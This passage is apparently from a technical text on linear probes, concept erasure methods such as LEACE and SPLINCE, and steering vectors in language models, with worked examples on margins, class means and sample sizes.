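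Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain why the method can damage other information. They prove that a max-margin probe may use unrelated features even when the concept's own features separate the examples perfectly. This happens if the unrelated features also separate the examples closest to the boundary, because using them widens the margin.

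For example, suppose the first coordinate represents gender and the second profession. The positive examples are at (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and the negative ones are at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). Profession averages zero in both classes, but the max-margin direction is (2, 1) because the examples nearest the boundary also differ in profession. Deleting that direction moves the class means from (2, 0) and (−2, 0) to (0.4, −0.8) and (−0.4, 0.8), so the profession coordinate now carries information about gender, which it did not before.

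In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the damage grew as the concept became more correlated with the network's main task, and eventually the main classifier did no better than guessing. A drop in performance after such a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the network had been using the concept.

### Equal class means

*LEACE* (2023) proves that after a deletion, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. This holds for any convex loss, such as the logistic loss.

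If the class means are equal, any linear predictor gives every class the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that score, so a constant prediction equal to that score does at least as well as the linear predictor. Conversely, if the means of two classes differ, moving the weights a short way from zero along the difference of means lowers the logistic loss, so a constant prediction is not the best.

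For two classes, deleting one direction is enough. For 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, but a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag.

Removing more than necessary to erase a concept can exaggerate how much a model depends on it. Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older method, which also equalises the class means but does not account for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the model did depend on the erased information. But the older method would have overstated how much.

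A probe can still score better than chance on some measures when the two classes have equal means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means need not bring AUROC down to 0.5, because AUROC measures ranking rather than a convex loss. Suppose that three positive examples score 1, 1 and −2 and three negative examples all score 0. Both classes average zero, but the AUROC is 0.67, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies five of the six examples correctly.

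The class means may also be equal overall but differ within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a classifier might still detect gender among nurses after a deletion that hides it in the full dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes SPLINCE, a newer method that equalises the class means while preserving the activations' covariance with the main task's labels. The method addresses part of the damage that Kumar and colleagues describe.

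### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to label more examples. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that larger sets of contrasting examples gave better steering vectors, although the difference between the class averages shrank. Noise lengthens a difference of means, so the vector gets shorter as the noise averages out. Labelling enough examples can be impractical, because with thousands of dimensions it can take tens of thousands before the classes overlap.

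More examples also help only if they vary in the right way. Noël estimated how reliably the scores distinguish between models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability would reach only 0.02 with unlimited task texts but one pair of prompts, and 0.54 with unlimited prompts.

A second remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions, for example by keeping the 100 directions with the most variance. This is easy to do, but it discards the concept if the concept lies in a direction with little variance. The selection must not use the labels. If 200 examples are labelled at random, a probe on 100 coordinates chosen in advance can separate them about half the time. That rises to almost every time if the 100 coordinates are chosen from 4,096 because they correlate best with the random labels.

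Paired inputs that differ only in the concept remove much of the noise, because whatever they share cancels when we subtract one activation from the other. If the unrelated variation in the two members of a pair has a correlation of 0.9, a difference of means needs about a tenth as many examples as it would with unpaired inputs to reach the same precision. In Noël's design, where the task text was identical within each pair, the direction from a single text had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. In another group's dataset, with more varied wording, the cosine was 0.14.

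Such pairs take a lot of work to write, and some concepts are hard to change without changing anything else. Pairs built from one template also give a precise direction only for that template, so the researcher needs several.

When none of this is feasible, the researcher can report a range of directions. If a separating direction has margin γ and the largest possible margin is γ*, its cosine with the max-margin direction is at least γ/γ*. This follows from the earlier proof that the max-margin weights are the shortest. If some direction is perpendicular to every training activation, the bound is exact, so the researcher can compute the range without training more probes.

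| Margin as a share of the largest | Lowest cosine with max-margin direction | Lowest cosine between two such directions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The range of directions depends on how much margin the researcher will give up and on the units of the activations. Using the range takes more work than using a single vector, because the researcher then has to check that a claim about steering or representation holds for several directions across it.
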